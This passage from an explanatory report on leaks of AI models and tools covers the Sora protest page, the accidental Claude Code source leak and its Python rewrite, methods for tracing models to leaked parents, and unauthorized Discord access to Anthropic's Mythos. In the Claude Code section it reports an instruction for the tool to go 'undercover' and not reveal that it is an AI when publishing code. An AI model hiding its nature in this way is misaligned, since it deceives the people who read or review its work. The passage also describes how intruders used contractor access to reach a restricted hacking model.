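The people sharing the files did not know who had leaked them. In *llama-3-405b-tokenizer*, aldigobbler reposted the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens for the model, and asked, "who even leaks these models lol?"

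## Sora in 2024: artists open a closed test in protest

On 26 November 2024, some artists calling themselves the PR Puppets put up a web page that let anyone make videos with Sora, an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI had given them free access as testers. Unlike the Miqu leaker, whose motive is unknown, they published their reasons along with the leak, accusing OpenAI of exploiting them. The company cut the page off about three hours later. The leak gave the public access to Sora but did not release its weights.

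### How the page worked

Sora made short, realistic videos from written descriptions. OpenAI first showed it in February 2024 without releasing it, so the public could judge it only by the clips the company published. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024), some visual artists, designers and filmmakers got early access to give the company feedback.

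The group built its page on Hugging Face, which also hosts small programs that people can use in a web browser. Visitors typed a description and got back a high-definition clip of up to 10 seconds. Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the program, found that it sent each request to OpenAI's own Sora API with a fixed set of credentials. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reported that he also found signs of several versions of Sora, and thought the page was probably using one that OpenAI called "turbo".

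Another user's copy of the program, PR-Puppets' *PR-Puppet-Sora*, has three files, the largest 15 kilobytes. The smallest version of Miqu was more than a million times the size of that file. Some reporters described a much bigger leak. Artnet News' *Artists With Early Access to A.I. Tool Release Blistering Open Letter* reported that the group had published Sora's code, but the page contained only its own code. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, described the leak correctly and noted that losing the whole model, with its code and weights, would have been far more damaging.

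Users hurried because they expected OpenAI to step in. PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) reproduced an X post in which one of them, Kol Tregaskes, shared the link and suggested duplicating the page, though he added that his own attempt had not worked. He was telling people to try the original, so the copies probably lacked the credentials. About a month later, the copy with the three files showed only an error message. People had kept NovelAI's image model and LLaMA in circulation by copying the files, but a copy of this page could not work without OpenAI's servers.

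According to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024), an account by one of the artists, visitors made 217 videos before the page stopped working. At 10 seconds each, that is at most about 36 minutes of film.

### The open letter

Elwes, Akten and colleagues explained the group's actions in *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, under a tab on the same page. It opens with two raised middle fingers drawn in text characters. They wrote that OpenAI had promised them roles as early testers, creative partners and red teamers (people who probe a system for faults and dangerous behaviour), but they had come to believe that it really wanted them for "art washing", or using their involvement to persuade the world that Sora was a useful tool for artists. heise online's *Criticism of OpenAI* took the term to mean using art to undercut critics.

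Their main complaint was that hundreds of artists were finding bugs, giving feedback and making experimental work without pay for a company valued at about $150 billion. They wrote, "ARTISTS ARE NOT YOUR UNPAID R&D". OpenAI was running a competition and would screen films by a few of the artists, but the writers considered this a very small return for the publicity the company would get.

Unpaid testing is common in the software industry, and many people are happy to report bugs in exchange for early access. The artists' stronger point was that OpenAI had to approve every video before a tester could share it. Companies have ordinary reasons to control what the public sees of an unfinished product, and a video generator can also produce harmful fakes. But this power also lets a company approve the impressive videos and hold back the disappointing ones, which makes what the testers publish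 close to advertising, and artists normally charge for that. The letter contains no example of a video that OpenAI refused to approve, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly the company applied the rule.

Elwes and the others stressed that they were not against AI as a tool for the arts, and said OpenAI would probably not have invited them if they were. The people who objected to NovelAI in 2022 mostly did not want companies to train models on their pictures at all. The Sora testers had been glad to join, but they disliked how OpenAI ran the programme and how the tool was turning out ahead of a possible release.

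They said they were opening Sora so that everyone could try the tool that about 300 artists could already use, and hoped that OpenAI would become "more open, more artist friendly" and support the arts beyond publicity stunts. In the rest of the letter, they urged artists to use open-source video tools, naming CogVideoX, Mochi 1, LTX Video and Pyramid Flow, and to train their own models on their own data. They admitted that many artists lacked the computers and skills for this, and invited toolmakers to provide something easier, with fair pay for the artists involved.

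The artists did not name a fee, set a deadline or ask OpenAI to publish Sora's weights. Connor Leahy's 2019 announcement about GPT-2 had included a date and a condition that would stop him. Without a similar offer for OpenAI to accept or refuse, it is harder to judge whether the protest worked.

### Who took part

About 20 of the roughly 300 artists testing Sora took part in the protest. The figure of 20 comes from The Washington Post, as reported by Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest* and by heise online. It is consistent with the letter, which now has 17 signatures from individuals and collectives, followed by "other anonymous Sora testers".

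Early reports were much less certain. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI's Sora may have been leaked by a group of early testers* reported only that at least two members of the programme were involved. C21Media's *Sora testers leak text-to-video platform in protest, accuse OpenAI of art washing* described the group as unidentified and its number of supporters as unknown, so the artists may have added some or all of their names after the first reports.

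The letter also linked to a petition that anyone who agreed could sign. The hundreds of later signers did not need to be testers, or even to have seen Sora, so their signatures show that they sympathized with the complaint, not that they helped open the tool.

The organisers were a mixed group too. Elwes credits "an anonymous hacktivist", a hacker with a political cause, with helping to bring the letter together, and lists 12 named and three anonymous co-editors. Two of the named co-editors are not among the signatories. Elwes describes the people who opened Sora to the public as "artists and activists". Nobody seems to have said publicly who wrote the program or whose credentials it used. The letter is good evidence of why the named artists protested, but the hacktivist may have had other reasons.

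### OpenAI's reply and the other testers

OpenAI rejected the accusations. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Washington Post that taking part was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". The company said it had been excited to give the artists free access and would continue to support them through grants, events and other programmes. According to The Decoder, it also said that testers only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private during development.

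This rebuts any suggestion that OpenAI forced people to work, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have paid them. In the same statement, OpenAI said that hundreds of artists had shaped Sora's development by helping it decide which features and safeguards to put first, which supports the protesters' claim that their testing had value. The press reports include no direct answer from OpenAI about the approval of videos, which it may have considered part of confidentiality.

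OpenAI paused Sora for all its early users while it investigated. If about 20 of 300 took part, some 280 artists lost access, at least for a while, over something they had not done. OpenAI could presumably have cancelled only the credentials the page was using, but in the first hours it may not have known whether other testers would do the same. The protesters could have foreseen a shutdown, though perhaps not one that covered everybody. In a line now above their letter, they blame OpenAI for shutting down access "for all artists" and do not apologise to the others.

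At least one other artist in the programme, André Allen Anjos, objected, saying that the protesters did not reflect the views of most participants. heise online quoted an unnamed musician from the same Washington Post report who called the critics a small minority, said that most testers were enthusiastic and thought that OpenAI was doing everything right. The musician was probably Anjos, so the two reports count as one source, and he had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

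More than nine in ten testers did not join, which supports his view. But some of them may not have known about the plan, and for those who did, joining would have meant breaking a promise of confidentiality and giving up the tool. A tester could also like Sora and share some of the protesters' views. In Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), an artist from the programme rated it among the most advanced video tools available but still wanted more accessible and open ones.

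OpenAI does not seem to have sued anyone. It could have argued that the artists broke their confidentiality terms, but it had lost very little, and a company accused of exploiting artists would have looked worse for suing some of them.

### A labour grievance

The artists' motive is unusually well documented because they gave their reasons on the day, many of them signed, and what they did fits what they wrote. Elwes wrote that they had decided to "burn their tokens", meaning the credentials that let them use Sora, and that they lost their access and any part in future OpenAI projects as a result. A lasting bad relationship with a leading company is a real loss for people who make art with AI, although Sora itself soon went on sale.

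The leak was a matter of principle and more than a personal grudge, since the artists objected to the treatment of hundreds of people, most of whom had not complained. It is less clear whether they acted mainly because they believed in openness or because they thought OpenAI was treating artists badly as workers.

The testers seem to have objected more to how OpenAI treated them than to Sora being closed. If OpenAI had paid them properly and let them publish whatever they made, most of the complaints in their letter would no longer have applied, even with Sora still closed. If it had instead published Sora's weights and paid them nothing, they could have escaped the approval rule by running the model themselves. But the company would still have had hundreds of people's work for free, which was their main complaint. They had also joined a closed programme on OpenAI's terms, which somebody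 who objected to closed models as such would probably have refused to do.

The protest therefore looks like a labour dispute in which the artists used open access as a tactic. Workers in a dispute usually strike, but OpenAI did not require its testers to work, and hardly anyone would have noticed if 20 out of 300 had stopped. A letter alone would have attracted less attention. Access to Sora was the one thing the artists had that the public badly wanted, and sharing it broke OpenAI's control over who could use the model and which results people saw. TechRadar's *The OpenAI Sora protest is just a taste of what’s coming* also treated the episode as a conflict between rich AI companies and the artists whose time and work they use, though it wrongly said the group had leaked "the full Sora".

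Some of the artists very likely do believe in open AI. They could have broken the approval rule more simply by posting their own unapproved videos, but they chose to let everyone in. They also spent a good part of the letter recommending open tools, which they did not need to do to make a point about pay. However, they praised open-source tools for freeing artists from gatekeeping, commercial interests and "serving as PR to any corporation". On this view, openness is valuable because it lets artists escape companies that treat them badly. Richard Stallman, by contrast, thought restricting software was wrong in itself, however well the company behaved.

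On 9 December, about two weeks after the protest, Elwes gave a different justification, asking why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits to artists if theirs was not off limits to OpenAI. There was some basis for suspecting that OpenAI had used artists' work without permission. As Engadget recalled, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had said in March that she was not sure whether Sora's training data included YouTube videos, and YouTube's chief executive warned the next month that training on them would break its terms of service. But the artists' letter does not mention copyright, and "training data" appears in it only in a list of things that they refused to be. The artists may have had this argument in mind in November, but Elwes's text is weaker evidence of that than the letter because it was written after the press coverage.

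Elwes's question is about fairness between two owners and assumes that artists' copyright deserves respect, so it also has little to do with a belief that information should be free. If a company licensed all its training data and then kept its model closed, someone who believes AI should be open would still object, but someone who only shared Elwes's concern would not.

Marc Rotenberg, an outsider to the protest who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, connected it most directly with open AI. He told Goldman that the leak was "deeply ironic" because OpenAI had begun as a company whose research was open to all. He thought that anyone judging by that original mission would celebrate what the artists had done. The artists did not make this argument in their letter.

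### What the protest achieved

The artists got international press coverage, and many people who had never heard of the test programme read about "art washing". The leak also gave the public its first chance to try Sora with its own prompts. This partly worked against the protesters, because many visitors were delighted, and one user quoted by Goldman called the results "incredible". The leak therefore gave OpenAI more of the free publicity that the artists had complained about providing.

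OpenAI does not seem to have announced any change to testers' pay or its publishing rules. It continued to present Sora through the work of selected artists. At an event on its online forum, OpenAI featured Will Selviz and Manuel Sainsily, whose short film *Protopica*, made with Sora, it had chosen for a series called Sora Selects. This is at least very similar to the competition and screenings the protesters had complained about.

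Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (10 December 2024) described Sora's public release, two weeks after the protest. People who paid for a premium version of ChatGPT could now use the tool that the page had opened for three hours, but only a small group of invited testers could make videos of people while OpenAI watched for misuse. The protest probably did not bring the release forward. On the day of the leak, The Decoder had already mentioned reports that a faster version might be coming soon, and the artists themselves had written about a possible release. Leaks of access to unreleased products are often short-lived, and the group that reached Claude Mythos in 2026 also depended on a company's servers.

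The protest page stayed online after OpenAI cut off its access to the model. It displays the letter and has a section for videos from the three hours, and Hugging Face's *PR Puppets* shows 662 likes for it. On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released a better model, described in its *Sora 2 is here* (2025), along with an app that let people put themselves into short videos. On 24 March 2026 it announced that it would close the app, the website and the API. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) pointed to the computing power Sora used when all the leading AI companies were short of it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026) quotes an article in The Verge that adds weak financial returns and stronger competitors as reasons, and reports that OpenAI also wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney. Neither account attributes the closure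 to the artists.

The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the API. In October The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company was looking for a way to bring the model back. According to 杨 (2026), a Chinese summary titled *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI was negotiating with a startup founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a former finance chief of Dropbox. The startup wanted to turn Sora into a professional tool for filmmakers. The two sides had not agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would receive the weights.

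These events support the artists' advice better than the protest did. When OpenAI decided that Sora cost too much to run, anyone who depended on it had to export their videos and find another tool. The developers of the four open tools in the letter may also lose interest in them, but artists who have downloaded the models can keep using them.

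## Claude Code in 2026: how online communities spread a leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI coding tool. The artists who opened Sora were acting for a cause, but nobody is known to have leaked this code on purpose. Developers still copied it many times within a day, and one of them rewrote much of it in another programming language.

### A debugging file in a routine update

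Claude Code lets programmers hand tasks to Anthropic's Claude models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, explains that some of its abilities come from the "harness", the software around the model that directs its use of other programs and limits its behaviour. Customers install the harness on their own computers, but Anthropic kept the readable source code private. The models run on the company's servers, and the leak did not include their weights.

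Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which developers download software. Version 2.1.88 contained a source map of about 60 megabytes. Before a release, a build program compacts the code into a form that people can hardly read, and a source map links this form back to the original so that engineers can trace errors. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that anyone could reconstruct the full source from this file. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. In either account, the public could get some 500,000 lines of code in about 1,900 files.

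According to Trend Micro, a security company, the leak happened because the build program, Bun, creates full source maps by default and Anthropic's list of files to leave out of the package did not cover them. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, blamed the release process rather than a person, saying that it had a few manual steps and the team had done one of them wrong. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the usual safeguards, which Anthropic denied. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025, so a weak process is a much better explanation than a sympathetic insider.

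Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, quickly found the file, and a post on X made it public. Readers searched the code and found dozens of unreleased features that looked finished, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is idle. A Wall Street Journal report quoted on Slashdot mentioned a virtual pet called "Buddy" and an instruction for Claude Code to go "undercover" in some cases and not reveal that it is an AI when publishing code. Anthropic could ask websites to delete the files, but competitors would still know its plans.

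### One notice and 8,100 repositories

Within hours copies were all over GitHub, the best known posted by a user called nirholas. Late the same day Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice. According to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, the notice named nirholas's repository and nearly 100 of its forks. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories.

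The difference comes from how GitHub treats forks. GitHub once disabled a repository and all its forks whenever it disabled any one of them. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* announced a stricter rule that required copyright owners to investigate and name each fork. GitHub later made an exception for large networks, and Meta used that exception against the LLaMA repositories. Anthropic's lawyers likewise claimed that most of the forks infringed, in a network 20 times larger.

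The claim was wrong for many of those repositories. GitHub also disabled forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which developers are free to fork. Nirholas's copy probably belonged to the same linked network. One developer, Theo, lost a fork in which he had only edited a skill (a set of instructions for the tool). Daniel San's fork contained only skills, examples and documentation. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the episode an abuse of copyright law.

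Cherny said the wider takedown was "not intentional", and Anthropic asked GitHub to act only on the repositories it had listed. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, writes that within hours the company had narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks. (The title is misleading, because 8,100 was the number of repositories, not notices.) Jenkins also gives GitHub's totals for 2025, when 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, about 18 per notice. Takedowns that affect many repositories are therefore fairly common, though few are as large as this one.

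The notice made exact copies harder to find on GitHub but did not affect torrents or storage spread across many computers. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) reported that people could still find the code in various forms on 1 April.

### Claw Code

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, expected Anthropic to act against copies, and spent the night rewriting the core of the harness in Python (the original is in TypeScript) instead. Jin used Codex, OpenAI's rival coding tool, and published the result on GitHub as Claw Code. *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by the coding-tool company Kilo, reports that the project collected 50,000 stars in roughly two hours. Stars are bookmarks that GitHub users can give to any project for free, so they measure attention better than use. *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, from There's AI For That, later listed 161,396 stars and 101,024 forks.

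Engineers have an established way to copy what a program does without copying its code. One team studies the original and writes a description, and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from that description. Jenkins says this separation is hard to claim for an AI tool that does the whole job overnight. Courts have yet to apply this method to AI, and Jenkins thinks Claw Code probably lacks originality and is a derivative of Claude Code. The project's maintainers say independent audits found none of Anthropic's code in it, but nobody has tested this claim in court.

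Anthropic's own copyright claim is also open to challenge, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code and a court might find that much of it lacks the human author that American copyright requires. A lawsuit over Claw Code would raise that question, so the company also had a practical reason not to sue.

Jenkins wrote on 30 April that Claw Code was still online. By then its maintainers had begun to distance it from its origin, adding a disclaimer that the leak was part of the project's background and that the repository now focused on Python code instead of the exposed files. They later started a Rust version, and maintained a second repository while the first changed owners.

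### The steps by which a leak spreads

The earlier weight leaks went through much the same steps as the Claude Code leak, although the steps overlap and not every leak goes through all of them.

| Step | Examples | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | the LLaMA torrent on 4chan; Anthropic's npm package | check releases beforehand; withdraw the file or cut off the link |
| Copying | torrents; GitHub forks; Shawn Presser's storage account | have large websites remove copies |
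| Checking that the files are real | an engineer's comparison of the leaked LLaMA with Meta's files | refuse to comment |
| Making them easy to use | llama.cpp; guides to NovelAI's paid features | offer a better product |
| Building on them | fine-tunes and merges of Miqu; Claw Code | pursue businesses that use the results |
| Relabelling | a project renamed from "NovelAI" to "ImageAI"; merges without a recipe | compare suspicious models with its own |
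| Resisting takedowns | fresh links, new uploads, rewritten code | very little |

A company has the most control before anything is public. *VibeGuard* (2026) proposes a set of automatic checks for AI-written code that run when a developer publishes a package. A check run when a programmer saves a change would have missed Anthropic's mistake, because the source map was a normal product of the build and did no harm until it went into the package. One VibeGuard check looks for packages with no list of what to include or leave out. If Trend Micro is right that Anthropic had such a list, its package would probably have passed. Another check, more useful here, opens each source map and reports whether it holds the original code or only positions within it.

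Once a leak is posted, the company has a few hours at most to contain it. Anthropic withdrew the faulty package and Meta shut off the LLaMA download link, but by then other people had copies.

Checking the files matters because people who want a leaked model or program will download almost anything with the right name. PiunikaWeb reported on 1 April that someone seemed to be targeting developers rushing to compile the leaked code, apparently with suspicious npm packages. In 2023, Civitai had similarly warned about fake copies of SDXL. A company that sends a takedown notice for the real files also confirms that they are authentic, since it has to say that the work is its own. If it kept quiet, downloaders would be less certain, but the copies would stay up.

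Communities can begin copying before anyone has decided to release anything. A few days before OpenAI published the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, repositories with those names appeared briefly on Hugging Face. People who noticed them shared screenshots and a configuration file, which describes a model's size and layout. It is unclear whether anyone saved a complete working copy of the weights. Somebody most likely made a page visible too early, and there is no sign of a deliberate leak by someone with a cause. Even a full copy would have given its owner the model only a few days early, as with the first Stable Diffusion.

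### Tracing a model to a leaked parent

Relabelling is the hardest step to study because it leaves no trace when it succeeds, but researchers have measured how well people record the ancestry of models in general. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face are listed with the model they came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) built family trees from the parents declared in the public descriptions of 1.86 million models there. The licence differed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs. Most of the changes were to looser terms, even where the parent's licence seems to forbid this. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone passing on a derivative to include its terms, but models under it often had children under licences with no such condition.

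Documentation also got shorter, with a parent's description about twice as long as its child's on average. The makers of these models openly named a parent, so terms and history get lost even when nobody is hiding anything. Someone disguising a leaked model would have little trouble making it look like the others. However, Laufer and colleagues relied on what uploaders declared, so their trees include a leaked ancestor only if an uploader named it.

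The weights themselves are better evidence. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that compares models using small samples of their weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. It takes the samples from the same positions in every model of the same shape, so it can compare them directly. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model still closely resembles its parent. In a test on real models, the tool picked the right parent for all 13 descendants and found no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. It can also read quantised files in the format in which Miqu leaked. One quantised copy of a Mistral model had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, where 1 means identical direction, and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

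Merges need more arithmetic. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are samples from two parents and y is a sample from the merged model. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted average:

y ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, where a₁ + a₂ = 1

The task is to find the shares a₁ and a₂. With more parents the formula just gets longer, but solving it directly works badly because the parents usually descend from the same base model and are almost identical, so very different shares fit the data about equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore subtract the shared base, x₀, from everything:

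y − x₀ ≈ a₁(x₁ − x₀) + a₂(x₂ − x₀)

This leaves only the change that each parent's own fine-tuning made. These changes usually differ a lot, which makes the shares much easier to work out. For a merge called Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the method gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still labelled the result ambiguous rather than a merge, because Bin Adil and Aamir set a high threshold to avoid mislabelling ordinary fine-tunes.

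The method needs a list of possible parents, which is a serious problem with leaks. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of another model off the list, the tool gave a share of 0.44 to a grandparent. Mistral trained Miqu from Llama 2, so a renamed descendant of Miqu would probably look like a descendant of Llama 2 if Miqu were not on the list. A descendant of NovelAI's first model could be mistaken for a descendant of Stable Diffusion in the same way. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), which proposes a way to rebuild whole family trees, explicitly assumes that no model in the tree is missing, but a leaked model may be missing because a website has removed it.

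The owner of a leaked model does not have this problem, because it can compare the original with any public file. Anyone has been able to do the same with NovelAI's first model since the company published it in 2024. A similar test could in principle check the accusation that AbyssOrangeMix contains that model, though modelDNA handles language models and somebody would have to adapt its method. Someone can also disguise a model by rearranging its weights without changing what it does, which defeats most but not all of modelDNA's comparisons. Distillation, in which a new model learns from another's answers, leaves nothing in the weights to find.

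In August 2026 Cisco, the network company, and VAIL, a firm that identifies models by their behaviour, compared two ways of tracing a model's origins. Cisco's method compares weights. VAIL feeds each model the same text and summarises the scores it gives to possible next tokens. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used NVIDIA's Nemotron models for the comparison because NVIDIA documents where they came from. Some started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama, and some from NVIDIA's own models.

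For each Nemotron model, Cisco and VAIL found the most similar models and counted how many were Qwen models. Cisco used the 15 nearest in a catalogue of 184 models, and VAIL the 100 nearest among 1,159. If Nemotron were unrelated to Qwen, Qwen's share of these neighbours should be near its share of the whole catalogue, or lower.

| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen neighbours, by weights (Cisco) | Qwen neighbours, by behaviour (VAIL) |
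|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documents, so the models' origins were still detectable after new training and release by a new publisher. NVIDIA's own models behaved more like Qwen than their weights would suggest, possibly because NVIDIA used text written by Qwen in some of its training. Individual models varied widely, though. Among the Nemotron models that started from Qwen, the share of Qwen neighbours by behaviour ranged from 0% to 54%.

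Cisco and VAIL studied declared ancestors, not leaked ones, and Chang and colleagues do not treat similarity alone as proof of descent. If a company suspects a rival of using its leaked model, finding that the two models are similar would be a reason to investigate and ask for training records. It would not be enough to prove that the rival used the model, and it could not show who leaked it.

### Why people spread leaks

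Jin, the best-documented of the people who spread Claude Code, had more than one reason for doing so. In the project's description, Jin wrote of a deep interest in "harness engineering", the study of how such tools connect a model to other programs. This interest predated the leak, since the Wall Street Journal had already reported that Jin used 25 billion tokens of Claude Code in a year. According to the Journal's report on the leak, as quoted on Slashdot, the programmer behind the rewrite, apparently Jin, wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown.

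That is close to a belief in openness, but it is weak evidence that Claw Code was a leak motivated by principle. Jin may have meant that everyone has a right to the code, or only that it was too interesting to lose. Also, if the rewrite is an independent program, it is not a leak.

Attention was plainly part of the appeal. The project's page put the claim that it was the fastest in GitHub's history to pass 50,000 stars before the description of what the software did. There was also some commercial interest. xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, gave Jin credit to use its Grok models, which Jin said had helped greatly.

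Many others wanted something useful from the leak. Kilo's timeline lists a discussion with more than 3,700 upvotes on a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, most of it about building similar tools around open-weight models. In a thread with more than 1,800 upvotes, a Claude Code user described using the leaked source to find and fix a fault that was wasting tokens. Someone could make that repair or upvote the thread without having any view on whether AI should be open.

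Avoiding payment was a weaker motive than it had been with NovelAI, where people could run the stolen model instead of paying for a subscription. The Claude Code harness is of limited use without a model, and Anthropic's models were still on the company's servers. People could use the leak for free only by connecting the harness's design to another model.

Some people did see the leak as a matter of principle. Jenkins quotes a developer who thought that the companies controlling computing power had too much of it and who welcomed "whoever left a window open at Anthropic's digital Versailles". A popular joke was that Anthropic was now more open than OpenAI. Both remarks show that the accident pleased people who distrust closed companies, but welcoming a leak is much easier than copying it, and neither remark is evidence of why anybody uploaded a file.

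Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who made the copies. Upvotes and stars come from a much larger audience, and a few developers account for most of the quotations. Most of the owners of the 8,100 disabled repositories gave no reason, and some of them had not copied the leak.

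## Claude Mythos in 2026: a group that wanted to try a restricted model

On 7 April 2026, a week after the Claude Code accident, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was keeping from the public because of its ability to hack into computer systems. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The members said they just wanted to try it. Curiosity had played a part in earlier cases, such as Shawn Presser's copy of LLaMA, but Presser was also defending a belief.

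### A head start for defenders

In testing, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working programs to exploit them. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had complete exploits by morning. The same ability helps defenders, who must find a flaw before they can fix it. Anthropic therefore gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model.

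The Next Web lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions around 40 further organisations. Other outlets put the total at about 40. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by 21 April Mozilla had used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

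This head start would last only until attackers got hold of something similar. Fortune had already reported that Mythos existed, after Anthropic left details about it in a database that anyone could read.

### What the group told Bloomberg

The intruders belonged to a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg at length, reports that they use bots to search GitHub and other websites for details that Anthropic and other companies have left unsecured. They reached Mythos using guesswork, the access one member had from working for an Anthropic contractor, and information from a data theft at Mercor, an AI training startup.

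Bloomberg relied on one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal and was apparently the member with the contractor's job. This person said the group was interested in "playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". The members had used Mythos regularly since 7 April, for tasks such as building simple websites, but had not asked it anything about cybersecurity. The person also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

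As proof, the person showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use Mythos at that time, but it does not confirm what the members had done over the previous two weeks, and one person was speaking for all of them. The person said the group chose tasks like the websites to avoid detection by Anthropic, which weakens the websites as evidence of good intentions. Someone who planned to try the model's hacking skills later would also have had a reason to start with websites.

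Accounts further removed from Bloomberg's report differ on the dates. In a Fortune opinion article, *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, Schappert (2026) dated the intrusion to February. The Verge, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), dated both the intrusion and the limited release to 7 April.

### What Anthropic said and did

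Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside supplier's systems. It said it had found no evidence that the intruders had reached anything beyond that supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems. It repeated this the next day in CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, which added that the company uses a small number of suppliers to help develop its models.

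The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the group from the journalists and had therefore missed two weeks of regular use. This is not certain, because companies do not always disclose what their staff have noticed. But the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, and Anthropic would presumably have shut out intruders it knew about.

Anthropic said it had revoked the access by 28 April and had no other concerns about who could reach the model, according to CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre. The centre cited reports of three intruders, while Bloomberg had reported a handful. Anthropic does not seem to have published the findings of its investigation, named the contractor or sued anyone. Bloomberg also withheld the contractor's name, for security reasons.

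The intrusion was limited in scale, but it was awkward for Anthropic because the company was suing the US Department of Defense, which had blacklisted it as a risk to the military's supply chain. The dispute concerned how safely anyone could control Anthropic's AI. In the first days after the report, The Next Web predicted that the news would help officials who doubted that Anthropic could control access to its own tools, and would complicate its case in court. One commenter on Slashdot was already declaring that the defence secretary had been right.

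### Curiosity as a motive

The group's use of Mythos was an access leak but not a leak on principle, because the members published no argument for it. They kept the model to themselves and tried to hide their use, whereas the artists who opened Sora put up a public page with an open letter.

Someone who believed in open AI, or who objected to a company handing out such an advantage as it liked, could have criticized how Anthropic restricted Mythos. The company had decided on its own who could use the model and had not published a full list. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) pointed out that it had reportedly left out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical systems in the United States. The person who spoke to Bloomberg had been promised anonymity but apparently raised no such complaint.

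Curiosity fits the facts better than a belief in openness, though a believer might have kept quiet to avoid losing the model. The channel followed unreleased models from several companies, so a grievance against Anthropic probably did not bring its members together. If they really could use other unreleased Anthropic models, trying Mythos continued a hobby they already had. They also kept Mythos within a small circle, as people who leak out of curiosity often do.

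The person's own explanation is also fairly believable, because a claim to have acted for the public good would have sounded better than "playing around". Still, anybody who has used a restricted hacking tool without permission has a reason to sound harmless, and "playing around" sounds much better than stealing or spying. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* was more sceptical, remarking that the public was being asked to trust an unknown group's word as well as Anthropic's.

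The decision to speak to Bloomberg is harder to explain. The group had chosen dull tasks to stay hidden, but then one member demonstrated the model to a news organisation, which predictably ended the access within a week. This person may have wanted to boast, to embarrass Anthropic or to warn people that its controls were weak. A warning would have been principled, but someone who mainly wanted a security hole closed would normally tell the company first and would not spend two weeks using it. It is also unclear whether the other members agreed to the disclosure.

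### Why harmless intentions did not remove the danger

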